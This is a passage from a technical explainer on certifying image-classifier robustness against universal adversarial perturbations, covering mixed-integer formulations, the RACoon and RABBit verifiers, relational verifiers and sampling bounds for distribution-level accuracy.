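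In the running example with a slope of 1, no δ lets the program set the variables for 3 and −3 both to 0, so the minimum is again 2/3. With a slope of 0, the program can set both to 0 at any δ, so the minimum is 1/3.

As written, the second and third constraints multiply a yes/no variable by a function of δ, which isn't linear. Four linear inequalities can replace each such product exactly, because one factor is always 0 or 1 and the other has known limits. It is also possible to avoid the products altogether. To count an input as wrong, the program only needs some wrong class whose bound is zero or less, not necessarily the hardest one. The constraints

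aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ τ·(1 − sᵢⱼ) and qᵢ ≥ 1 − Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

are enough for this, and they lead to the same minimum. The version of Banerjee and Singh also avoids multiplying by δ. It gives each margin its own variable, which has to lie above the linear bound. It can therefore take several linear bounds for the same margin and use whichever is highest at each δ. With both slopes in the program, the running example again gives 2/3.

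### Choosing the large constant

τ switches a constraint off when the constraint shouldn't apply. For this it has to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of an input's bounds, at every allowed δ. If τ is too small, the program silently excludes some perturbations, and the "certificate" may be false.

For the inputs 3 and −3 with a slope of 1, the bounds range from −1.8 to 2.2, so τ = 2.2 is safe. With τ = 0.3, the third constraint would require both bounds to lie between −0.3 and 0.3, which limits δ to between −0.05 and 0.05. Both bounds are positive there, so the program would wrongly report that both inputs always survive, even though δ = −0.5 fools the network on the input 3.

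A safe value is easy to compute by summing |bᵢⱼ| + ε·(the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in aᵢⱼ) over the wrong classes for each input, and taking the largest total.

Making τ far larger than necessary is safe but slows the solver. A solver usually begins by letting the yes/no variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a quick lower bound on the answer. The third constraint then requires only that qᵢ be at least the input's bound divided by τ. If the input's bound is 0.2, qᵢ must be at least 0.09 with τ = 2.2, but only 0.0002 with τ = 1,000. With the larger τ, the quick lower bound is close to zero, and the solver has to try many more combinations of the yes/no variables.

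The same trade-off arises when a program encodes ReLUs directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) recommends making such constants as tight as possible while keeping them valid. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake replaced each ReLU's separate lower and upper limits with a single, looser symmetric constant, and the average solving time on a digit-classification network rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds per image.

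If the solver runs out of time, it reports the lowest accuracy it has found and a proved lower bound on the minimum, but only the lower bound is a certificate. Since the minimum is a whole number of inputs divided by k, the verifier can round the bound up to the next multiple of 1/k. For 100 inputs, a bound of 0.783 certifies 79% accuracy.

### Why the program doesn't grow with the network

The program has one variable qᵢ for each input and one variable sᵢⱼ for each pair of input and wrong class. For 100 inputs and ten classes, that is 100 + 900 = 1,000 yes/no variables. This count doesn't depend on the number of neurons in the network, because the linear bounds summarize all the hidden layers before the solver starts.

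An exact program has to describe the hidden layers as well. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU, whose input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, with a yes/no variable p and four constraints on its output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·p, y ≤ z − l·(1 − p).

If p = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If p = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. A stable ReLU needs no yes/no variable.

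To make the k-UAP calculation exact, the program needs a copy of this encoding for every unstable ReLU in every execution. In the running example that adds only two variables, and the exact program finds 2/3 without any slopes to choose. Real networks need many more. Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in two digit networks with the same layout and 4,804 ReLUs each, at a budget of 0.1. The average was 121 per image for a network trained for certification and 546 for an adversarially trained one. Conv-4-layer, one of the networks that Zeng and colleagues tested, appears to have the same layer sizes. At those averages, 100 images would need the following numbers of yes/no variables:

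| program | for the hidden layers | for classes and counting | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear bounds | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| exact, network trained for certification | 12,118 | 1,000 | 13,118 |
| exact, adversarially trained network | 54,590 | 1,000 | 55,590 |

The exact encoding works well for one image at a time. For the network trained for certification, Tjeng and colleagues settled all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processors, which gave the network's exact robust accuracy at that perturbation budget. They could do this because each image was a separate problem with about 121 yes/no variables for its ReLUs. A shared δ joins the images into one problem, so the solver can no longer solve them separately.

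One could also keep the four constraints but let p take any value between 0 and 1. The program would then need no yes/no variables for the hidden layers, and its bounds would often be tighter than those from a single linear function for each margin. But it would still need continuous variables for the neurons in every execution, which comes to several hundred thousand for 100 images and 4,804 ReLUs.

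Network size still affects the I/O formulation because the verifier must first compute the linear bounds, which tend to loosen as layers are added.

### How much sharing adds on real networks

Zeng and colleagues tested three convolutional networks for digits and two residual networks for CIFAR-10. Conv-small and Conv-4-layer have three hidden layers each and differ only slightly in size. Conv-big has six. Each result is again an average over three runs of 100 random images. In the tables, the first figure is the percentage certified when the verifier treats each image alone, and the second is the percentage certified with a shared δ. These are the results for digits:

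| training | ε | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4/255 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 93.3 → 95.3 | 41.7 → 45.3 |
| ordinary | 6/255 | 80.7 → 86.3 | 69.0 → 78.7 | 6.7 → 8.7 |
| ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3 → 63.3 | 40.7 → 52.0 | 0 → 0 |
| adversarial | 16/255 | 94.7 → 95.3 | 96.7 → 97.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| adversarial | 32/255 | 34.7 → 44.3 | 54.3 → 67.0 | 0 → 0 |

For CIFAR-10 they used only adversarially trained networks, because ordinary training left the networks very vulnerable even at 1/255:

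| ε | ResNet-2B | ResNet-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 43.3 → 46.3 | 51.0 → 54.7 |
| 3/255 | 28.7 → 33.0 | 0 → 0 |

The largest gain is 12.7 percentage points, for the adversarially trained Conv-4-layer at 32/255. At small budgets the gain is necessarily small because the individual verifier leaves few images uncertified, so the share of those images that the shared δ recovers is more informative. For Conv-small and Conv-4-layer, that share is between 10% and 31%. For Conv-big and the two residual networks, it is only 2% to 7%, excluding the cases where both figures are zero.

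The averages are rough because they come from only three runs. For the adversarially trained Conv-small at 32/255, the reported spread between runs is 5.3 points without sharing and 9.4 with it, about as large as the gain from sharing. This spread mostly reflects which images were drawn, so it gives little reason to doubt that sharing helps. On the same images and with the same linear bounds, the shared program can never certify fewer images than the program without sharing.

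In three cases both methods certify nothing. For the shared program, this means a single δ makes at least one bound zero or negative on each of the 100 images. The bounds are probably too loose for this to show a real weakness in the network. At δ = 0 the linear bound equals bᵢⱼ, which can be negative even when the network classifies the unperturbed image correctly, as with the slope of 0 in the running example. If every image has a wrong class with a negative bᵢⱼ, then δ = 0 makes the certified accuracy zero, and requiring the images to share δ can't raise it.

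The residual networks fit this explanation. ResNet-4B has higher certified accuracy than the smaller ResNet-2B at 1/255, but at 3/255 its certified accuracy drops to zero while ResNet-2B keeps 33%. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that looser bounds may be why their larger networks do worse. If an attack on ResNet-4B at 3/255 left many images correctly classified, that would support this explanation, though it wouldn't raise the certified accuracy.

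Banerjee and Singh later reran the method on 14 combinations of network and budget, with sets of 20 digits or 10 photographs. Sharing δ raised the average certified accuracy by up to 9.5 points, from 38.5% to 48.0% on an ordinarily trained digit network at ε = 0.08. It did not raise it in three of the 14 cases, all of them networks trained for certification. Each set took between 0.9 and 3.5 seconds, compared with at most 1.9 seconds for the individual verifier.

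Banerjee and Singh attribute the modest gains to the method computing its linear bounds separately for each execution, with fixed slopes. The executions are also related inside the network. In the running example, the inputs to the two unstable ReLUs are 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. These always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, which is enough to keep that execution correct. Bounds with a slope of 1 preserve this relation because they still contain δ, but bounds with a slope of 0 lose it.

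Some verifiers for other properties track such relations. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, check that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. Their verifier bounds the difference between each neuron's values in the two executions. For example, if a ReLU's input is negative in both, its outputs differ by zero, however far apart its two inputs are. They describe relational verification as "much underexplored" compared with verifying one input at a time. For universal perturbations, a smaller change is to keep the linear program and choose the slopes of all the executions jointly to raise t* instead of each input's own minimum.

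## Splitting into cases while keeping the perturbation shared

RACoon, Banerjee and Singh's verifier, replaces every unstable ReLU with straight lines. For a small subset of the inputs, it chooses the slopes of these lines together to raise the subset's joint bound, a lower bound on the largest of the subset's margins that holds for every shared δ. α,β-CROWN removes those lines by splitting ReLUs into cases, but it handles each input separately. RABBit, which Suresh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, combines this splitting with RACoon's joint treatment of executions.

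### Four cases for two inputs

In the running example, the inputs 3 and −3 each have one unstable ReLU. It receives 0.5 + δ for the input 3 and 0.5 − δ for −3. Splitting both by sign gives four cases:

| 0.5 + δ | 0.5 − δ | possible δ | margin at 3 | margin at −3 | larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.2 + 2δ | 0.2 − 2δ | at least 0.2 |
| positive | negative | 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 + 2δ | −0.8 | at least 1.2 |
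| negative | positive | −1 to −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 − 2δ | at least 1.2 |
| negative | negative | none | −0.8 | −0.8 | cannot occur |

The network would be wrong on both inputs only in the last case, which requires the same δ to be below −0.5 and above 0.5. An individual verifier handles these two conditions in separate proofs, so the contradiction never arises.

This pair doesn't actually need splitting, because a slope of 1 in both executions already proves the bound of 0.2. The following pair of margins does need it, with δ again between −1 and 1:

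p(δ) = ReLU(δ + 0.5) − ReLU(δ) − 0.25 and q(δ) = p(−δ).

The first margin, p, is −0.25 up to δ = −0.5, rises to 0.25 at δ = 0 and stays there. The second margin, q, is the mirror image of p about δ = 0. Each input has a perturbation that fools the network, but p is 0.25 for every δ ≥ 0 and q is 0.25 for every δ ≤ 0, so no single δ fools the network on both inputs.

| method | proved lower bound on the larger of p and q |
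|---|---|
| shared δ with the best slopes, no splitting | −0.25 |
| splitting, each input alone | −0.25 |
| splitting with a shared δ | 0.25 |

Without splitting, the best joint slopes give the linear bounds 0.5δ − 0.25 and −0.5δ − 0.25, which both equal −0.25 at δ = 0. Splitting each input separately finds the exact minimum of each margin, which is also −0.25. Splitting the second ReLU in both executions while keeping δ shared gives 0.25 in all four cases.

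### Strong bounding: splitting several executions at once

Suresh and colleagues' first procedure, strong bounding, tries to prove that a subset S of n inputs has no common perturbation. The verifier treats the n executions as one large network made of n copies side by side. It scores every unstable ReLU in every copy by how much splitting it should improve the bound, then splits the highest-scoring ones. One case can therefore fix the signs of ReLUs in several executions.

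Within a case, each execution i has a linear bound aᵢ·δ + bᵢ, which depends on its slopes αᵢ and its split multipliers βᵢ. The verifier needs a lower bound on the largest of the n margins. A weighted average never exceeds the largest of the numbers it averages, so for any weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1,

largest margin ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ·bᵢ − ε·‖Σᵢ λᵢ·aᵢ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Coefficients with opposite signs cancel inside the sum before the absolute values are taken, which is how one input's bound improves another's. Gradient ascent adjusts the slopes, multipliers and weights together, with 20 steps for each case. If the lowest result over all the cases is positive, or zero where a tie counts as correct, S has no common perturbation.

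The multipliers also deal with impossible cases. In the last case of the running example, both ReLUs receive negative numbers, so the verifier may add a multiple of each to its margin's bound:

−0.8 + β₁·(0.5 + δ) for the input 3, and −0.8 + β₂·(0.5 − δ) for −3.

With equal weights and β₁ = β₂ = β, the δ terms cancel and the average is −0.8 + β/2, which is positive once β exceeds 1.6 and grows without limit as β increases. For the input 3 alone, the minimum of the first expression over the budget is −0.8 − 0.5β, so the best bound an individual verifier can get is −0.8, at β = 0.

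The drawback of strong bounding is that the cases multiply. If each of n executions has c cases, there are cⁿ combinations to bound. In the time it takes to bound m cases, strong bounding can therefore give each execution only about m^(1/n) of them, assuming an even spread. Splitting the executions separately gives each one m/n. For m = 1,024:

| executions in the subset | cases per execution, split together | cases per execution, split separately |
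|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 512 |
| 3 | 10 | 341 |
| 5 | 4 | 205 |
| 10 | 2 | 102 |

Splitting into two or four cases means splitting only one or two ReLUs in each execution, which makes little difference in a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs.

### Strong branching: splitting one execution and keeping the coefficients

The second procedure, strong branching, splits each execution separately, so it can go much deeper. But each case has its own linear bound, and a mixed-integer program with hundreds of bounds per input would be too slow. Keeping only the lowest value, as an individual verifier does, would discard the dependence on δ.

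Strong branching therefore fixes a vector of coefficients c in advance and looks for the largest constant d such that

margin on xᵢ + δ ≥ c·δ + d, for every δ within the budget.

For a given c, the best d is the minimum of the margin minus c·δ. Finding it is an ordinary single-input problem, so RABBit can reuse α,β-CROWN's method for choosing splits. In a case where the margin has the linear lower bound a·δ + b, the margin minus c·δ is at least b − ε·‖a − c‖₁, and gradient ascent raises this value by adjusting the slopes and multipliers. The lowest value over all the cases is a valid d. The verifier therefore ends with one linear function for each choice of c, however many cases it examines.

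The choice of c matters because a perturbation that lowers the bound for one input has to raise the bound for another. RABBit takes the coefficients from the linear bounds behind RACoon's joint bounds, giving priority to the subsets of inputs for which RACoon came closest to a proof.

For the margin p with c = 1/3, the best constant without splitting is −1/3, and splitting raises it to −1/12. By symmetry, q has the bound −δ/3 − 1/12. Both bounds are negative at δ = 0, so the pair remains unproved. Neither more splitting nor another c would help, because any linear function that stays below p at δ = −0.5 and δ = 1 is at most −1/12 at δ = 0, even though p is 0.25 there. Strong bounding avoids this limit because it can use a different linear bound in each case. If the constant in p were −0.1 instead of −0.25, the refined bounds would be δ/3 + 1/15 and −δ/3 + 1/15. At least one of these is positive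 for every δ, so strong branching would succeed.

### Combining the results in one program

For k inputs, RABBit proceeds as follows:

1. α-CROWN certifies the inputs it can, and RACoon computes joint bounds for small subsets of the rest.
2. RABBit picks the uncertified inputs with the highest α-CROWN bounds, up to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for handwritten digits. It runs strong branching on each. If the new bound is positive for every δ, the input counts as certified.
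3. It again picks up to 10 or 24 of the inputs that remain, and runs strong bounding on subsets of them until time runs out. It starts with the subsets for which RACoon's joint bound was highest.

During steps 2 and 3 it repeatedly solves a mixed-integer program, and it keeps the highest accuracy proved so far. Let I be the set of uncertified inputs, and let zᵢ be a yes/no variable for each of them. The program minimises

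(1/k) · ( k − |I| + Σᵢ zᵢ )

over δ and the zᵢ, with two kinds of constraint. First, zᵢ must be 1 if the linear bounds for input i, including those from strong branching, show that it is correct at δ. Second, for every subset S that strong bounding has proved free of a common perturbation,

Σ zᵢ over the members of S ≥ 1.

The second kind adds no variables to the program and can use a proof with thousands of cases without listing their linear bounds. In the running example, the input 10 is certified and the constraint for the other two is z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1, so the minimum is (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

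Proofs about overlapping subsets of inputs can guarantee more than a count of disjoint subsets. Suppose no single perturbation makes the network misclassify any two of three inputs. Any two of the three pairs share an input, so counting disjoint pairs guarantees only that one input stays correctly classified. But at most one input can fail under any perturbation, so at least two stay correct. For ten inputs, proofs for all 45 pairs would guarantee nine correct classifications, while a single proof for the whole set would guarantee one.

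Pairs are harder to prove than larger subsets because adding an input to a subset never lowers its largest margin. Ranking subsets by their joint bound therefore tends to favour larger ones, whose constraints are less informative.

### What splitting and sharing each contribute

Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on the same nine networks and image sets as the individual verifiers. Each network had ten sets of 50 images, with a limit of 50 minutes per set. Eight of the networks have about 80,000 parameters, and the "large" one has 2.5 million. DiffAI, SABR and CITRUS are training methods that make a network easier to certify.

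The first table gives the average percentage of images certified by the seven earlier verifiers. CROWN and α-CROWN verify each image separately and do not split into cases. RACoon and "I/O", the method of Zeng and colleagues, use the shared δ but also do not split. The last three split but verify each image separately, and MN-BaB also uses a relaxation that links several neurons at a time.

| network | ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | I/O | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN |
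|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1/255 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 44.4 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 2/255 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, large | 2/255 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |
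| digits, standard | 0.07 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| digits, DiffAI | 0.13 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| digits, SABR | 0.15 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 |
| digits, CITRUS | 0.15 | 28.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 73.0 |

The second table compares the best of these with RABBit and with each of its procedures used alone.

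| network | best earlier verifier | strong bounding | strong branching | RABBit | RABBit's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 62.2 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 55.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 79.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, large | 61.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 1.4 |
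| digits, standard | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 0.6 |
| digits, DiffAI | 77.0 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| digits, SABR | 60.2 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| digits, CITRUS | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 1.6 |

(Suresh and colleagues print a gain of 1.6 for the large network, but their own percentages give 1.4.)

RABBit has the highest figure for every network. Its gains of 0.6 to 4.8 points over the best earlier verifier correspond to 3 to 24 more images out of 500, or 4% to 20% of the images that verifier left uncertified. Every verifier ran on the same sets, so chance differences between sets don't explain the gains.

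For all nine networks, the best earlier verifier splits into cases but ignores the shared δ. Comparing four of the verifiers roughly separates the effect of splitting from the effect of using the shared δ. α-CROWN does neither, RACoon only uses the shared δ, α,β-CROWN only splits, and RABBit does both.

| | neither | sharing only | splitting only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 45.4 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
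| average over the nine networks | 55.0 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 73.2 |

On average, splitting alone adds 13.9 points. Sharing the perturbation adds 2.6 points without splitting and 4.4 after it. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, sharing adds nothing without splitting but 3.2 points after it. This is probably because loose linear bounds can hide a real conflict between two inputs, as they do for p and q. But on the large CIFAR-10 network and the CITRUS digit network, sharing adds less after splitting than before, perhaps because splitting has already certified some of the same images individually.

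The comparison somewhat understates what sharing can do without splitting, because RACoon bounds each subset once and leaves the rest of its 50 minutes unused. RABBit's advantage over α,β-CROWN does not depend on the time limit, since RABBit was ahead throughout on the three CIFAR-10 networks for which Suresh and colleagues plotted accuracy against time.

All these percentages exclude images that the network misclassifies without a perturbation. The standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 62.9% of test images, so its 65.4% corresponds to roughly 41% of all test images.

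A smaller experiment included RaVeN, the verifier of Banerjee and colleagues, which tracks linear relations between the executions at every layer. This takes a lot of computation when k is large, so the experiment used sets of five images. RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN on five networks. The largest gain was on the DiffAI digit network, from 66% to 82%. Splitting alone may account for much of the improvement, since the comparison did not include a verifier that splits but treats each image separately.

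### When each procedure is worth its time

Used alone, the two procedures perform too similarly to tell which is better. Strong bounding is ahead on five networks, strong branching is ahead on two, and they tie on the other two. They never differ by more than 0.8 points, or four images in 500. Running both improves on the better one by 0.2 to 1.6 points, so they evidently recover partly different images.

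Strong branching is the natural first step when many inputs remain uncertified. The computation it needs grows with the number of inputs, not the number of subsets, and the program can combine an input's improved bound with the bounds of any other inputs. It also certifies some inputs outright. It stops helping once the linear bound touches the true margin, as it does for p, because no further split can raise the constant.

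Strong bounding is most promising for subsets of two or three inputs whose joint bound is only slightly negative. On these subsets, it can still split each execution fairly deeply and follow margins that no single linear function describes well. On four networks, it raised the average joint bound by 41% to 109% over RACoon's. These percentages are hard to interpret because the bound can be negative or close to zero, and a larger bound adds a constraint only if it reaches zero.

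Neither procedure can succeed on a subset that has a common perturbation. An attack can identify many such subsets in advance. If it finds one δ that fools 7 of 10 inputs, then 127 of the 1,023 subsets have a common perturbation and the verifier can skip them. The published algorithm does not include this step.

### Why RABBit is still incomplete

Banerjee and Singh point out that combining joint bounds with ReLU splitting could give a complete relational verifier. Fixing the sign of every unstable ReLU makes the margins exactly linear in each case, so a linear program can determine whether the case contains a common perturbation. Doing this for every subset would give the exact k-UAP accuracy.

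RABBit falls far short of that. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN leaves about 19 of 50 images uncertified, and strong bounding considers at most ten of those that remain after strong branching. The others contribute only through their linear bounds. Ten inputs have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and one difficult subset can use up the remaining time. Gradient ascent can also stop before it reaches the best bound for a case.

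The gap between RABBit's figures and the true k-UAP accuracy is therefore unknown. Measuring accuracy under attack would limit how large the gap can be, but the published comparison doesn't include that measurement.

### Relational verifiers since RABBit

In an August 2026 paper, Fukuda and colleagues describe RABBit as the only earlier relational verifier they know of that uses branch and bound. RABBit's results therefore appear to be the best published for the k-UAP problem. Newer verifiers mostly address global robustness, meaning that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs.

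SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, splits on which of two executions gives a neuron the larger value. This gives tighter limits on how far apart the neuron's two ReLU outputs can be. The table compares SABRE with a version that splits single ReLUs, as RABBit does, by the number of problems each solved that RaVeN could not.

| problems | splitting on differences | splitting single ReLUs |
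|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance | 67 | 12 |
| digits, fully connected network | 54 | 23 |
| digits, convolutional network | 27 | 6 |
| traffic signs | 33 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 28 |

On CIFAR-10, which method solves more problems depends on how far apart the two inputs may be. With a limit of 1/256, splitting single ReLUs solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. With a limit of 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and splitting single ReLUs solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on differences helps less when the differences are small, and that the many unstable ReLUs in this network reduce the benefit of each split.

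None of these results is a comparison with RABBit, which solves a different problem. SABRE's split is also unlikely to transfer directly. In the k-UAP problem, two perturbed inputs differ by xᵢ − xⱼ whatever δ is, so the differences in the first layer are constant and there is nothing to split. In the running example, the first ReLU receives 0.5 + δ for the input 3 and −5.5 + δ for −3, which are always 6 apart. The useful relation in this example is between two different ReLUs, whose inputs 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ add up to 1. Differences in deeper layers do vary with δ, so the split could still help there.

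*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, which tries to prove that any two similar inputs receive the same class if the network is confident about both. It bounds the two executions and their difference together, layer by layer. It handled a network with 500 ReLUs, while the earlier verifier for this property had been tested on at most 15. Proofs can still be slow. For an aircraft controller with 300 ReLUs and inputs at most 0.001 apart, TwoSafe took 146 seconds with a 99% confidence threshold and almost two hours with a 60% threshold.

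TwoSafe splits the range of the inputs instead of the signs of ReLUs. Cutting the input space in two and checking each half separately would miss pairs with one input in each half, so Athavale and colleagues let the pieces overlap.

The k-UAP problem has no such complication because there is only one δ, so halving its range can tighten the bounds of every execution at once. In the running example, two cases are enough. If δ ≥ 0, the unstable ReLU for the input 3 receives at least 0.5, so the margin there is at least 0.2. If δ ≤ 0, the same holds for −3. But for a digit image, δ has 784 components, and halving the range of each would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cases. Splitting δ is therefore practical mainly when a few numbers determine the whole perturbation, as in a uniform change of brightness.

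## From k inputs to the whole distribution

A certified k-UAP accuracy covers k particular inputs, but a network in use meets others. What matters there is the accuracy over the whole distribution:

U(δ) = the probability that the network classifies x + δ correctly, for a random input x.

Let δ* be the allowed perturbation that minimizes U, so U(δ*) is the worst-case accuracy for the distribution. Nobody can compute this accuracy directly, but Zeng and colleagues proved that a certificate on a random sample gives a lower bound on it.

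### The sampling theorem

Draw k inputs independently from the distribution, and let C be their certified k-UAP accuracy. For any ξ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ξ:

U(δ) ≥ C − t*(ξ, k) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The deduction t*(ξ, k) has nothing to do with the optimum t* of the earlier linear program. It is the positive solution t of

(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/k)·ln(1/ξ).

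It might seem that the proof has to show that the sample is representative at every allowed δ, which for a digit image means every point of a 784-dimensional box. In fact it only needs one point, δ*:

1. C is a minimum over all allowed δ, so it is at most the share of the sample that the linear bounds certify at δ*.
2. δ* depends on the network and the distribution but not on the sample. At this fixed δ*, each input is either certified or not, like an independent toss of the same biased coin. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the share in the sample exceeds the share in the distribution by no more than t*(ξ, k).
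3. The linear bounds lie below the true margins, so the share of the distribution that they certify at δ* is at most U(δ*).

Together these steps give U(δ*) ≥ C − t*(ξ, k), and U(δ) is at least U(δ*) for every other δ.

The first step still works if the solver stops early, because the lower bound the solver has proved by then is also at most the share certified at δ*. The third step can lose accuracy. Zeng and colleagues also state a sharper version of the theorem, which adds back the difference between U(δ*) and the share of the distribution certified at δ*. Nobody knows this difference for a real network, but it shrinks as the linear bounds get tighter.

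The theorem works in only one direction, so a low k-UAP accuracy does not show that a network is weak on the whole distribution. If the sample contains only input 3 from the running example, its k-UAP accuracy is 0, although no δ lowers the accuracy over all three inputs below 2/3. A perturbation fitted to a few inputs can lower accuracy on them far more than on the distribution. To show that a network is weak on the distribution, a tester has to try the perturbation on new inputs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with their 50,000 images.

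### How much to deduct

Zeng and colleagues use Bennett's inequality in the second step. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard result, gives the simpler deduction √(ln(1/ξ)/(2k)). At 90% confidence (ξ = 0.1), the two compare as follows:

| inputs in the sample | deduction in the theorem | deduction from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
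| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Hoeffding's inequality always gives the smaller deduction here. Bennett's inequality is useful when the variance is known to be small, but the proof replaces the unknown variance with 1/4, the largest value it can have for a yes-or-no outcome, and so loses that advantage.

An exact binomial calculation gives a stronger guarantee than both. If a verifier certifies 11 of 20 inputs, the theorem guarantees 27% for the distribution and Hoeffding's inequality 31%. The exact calculation guarantees about 39%, which is the share p at which 11 or more successes in 20 draws would have a probability of 10%. The same proof justifies using this calculation, because its guarantee rises with the number of certified inputs.

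More confidence requires more inputs. Going from 90% to 99% doubles ln(1/ξ), so it takes twice as many inputs to keep the same deduction.

For small samples, the deduction can halve the certified accuracy. Banerjee and Singh used RACoon to certify a worst-case accuracy of 54.0% on sets of 20 digits, for an ordinarily trained network with ε = 0.08. Applying the theorem with k = 20 lowers this bound to about 26% for the whole distribution.

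Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 digits to bound the worst-case accuracy of the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer network at ε = 6/255. They obtained a bound of at least 84.73% with 90% confidence. Adding back the deduction of 0.035 gives a certified accuracy of about 88.2% on the sample. With 100 digits, the certified accuracy was 78.7%, which would support a bound of only 67.2%. The larger sample gave a better bound because the deduction was smaller and the certified accuracy was higher. Some of the rise in certified accuracy may come from which digits were in the samples, but there is also a reason to expect it to rise with sample size.

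### Averaging over batches

If we split a dataset into equal batches of k inputs, the average of their k-UAP accuracies is at most the worst-case accuracy on the whole dataset. Each batch's k-UAP accuracy is a minimum over all allowed perturbations, including the worst δ for the whole dataset, so it is no higher than the batch's accuracy at that δ. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* proves this bound for a finite dataset. The same argument shows that for random batches of any size k, the expected k-UAP accuracy is at most U(δ*).

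The expected value also cannot fall as k grows. Let δ be the worst perturbation for a batch of k + 1 inputs. Leaving out each input in turn gives k + 1 smaller batches, and their accuracies at δ average to the accuracy of the full batch. Each smaller batch may have an even worse perturbation of its own, so its minimum accuracy is at most its accuracy at δ.

In the running example, the distribution picks 3, −3 or 10 with equal probability. Independent draws can repeat an input, so these averages differ from the earlier ones, which used sets of distinct inputs.

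| k | expected k-UAP accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| whole distribution | 0.67 |

At k = 1, the value is ordinary robust accuracy, and it is lowest there because the attacker can fit δ to the only input in the batch. A batch of 20 nearly always contains both 3 and −3, and no single δ makes the network misclassify both. The value still stays below 2/3 because one of them usually appears more often than the other by chance, and the worst δ targets the more frequent one.

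Averaging also makes the deduction smaller. Each batch's certified accuracy is at most the share of its inputs certified at δ*, and δ* is the same for all batches. The average certificate is therefore at most the share of all inputs certified at δ*, so the deduction depends on the total number of inputs rather than the batch size.

This changes the result for the 54.0%, which is an average over ten batches of 20 inputs. If the batches were independent, the right amount to subtract is the one for 200 inputs, 0.08, which gives a lower bound of about 46% for the whole distribution. The 26.5% that Banerjee and Singh report is a valid bound but lower than necessary.

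*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* divides whole test sets into batches of five. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, its network's certified accuracy averaged 66.98% across the batches. This is a lower bound on the worst-case accuracy on that test set, with no deduction. For the distribution behind the test set, the deduction at 90% confidence is 0.011, which leaves about 65.9%. With a single batch of five, the deduction would be 0.62.

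### Choosing k

The deduction depends only on the total number of inputs, so the remaining choice is how to divide them into batches. Larger batches have a higher expected accuracy, but a verifier may be unable to prove it.

Suresh and colleagues varied k for two CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification and found that relational verifiers certified a higher share of inputs when k was larger. Their overall time limit was one minute per input, so a larger batch also got more time.

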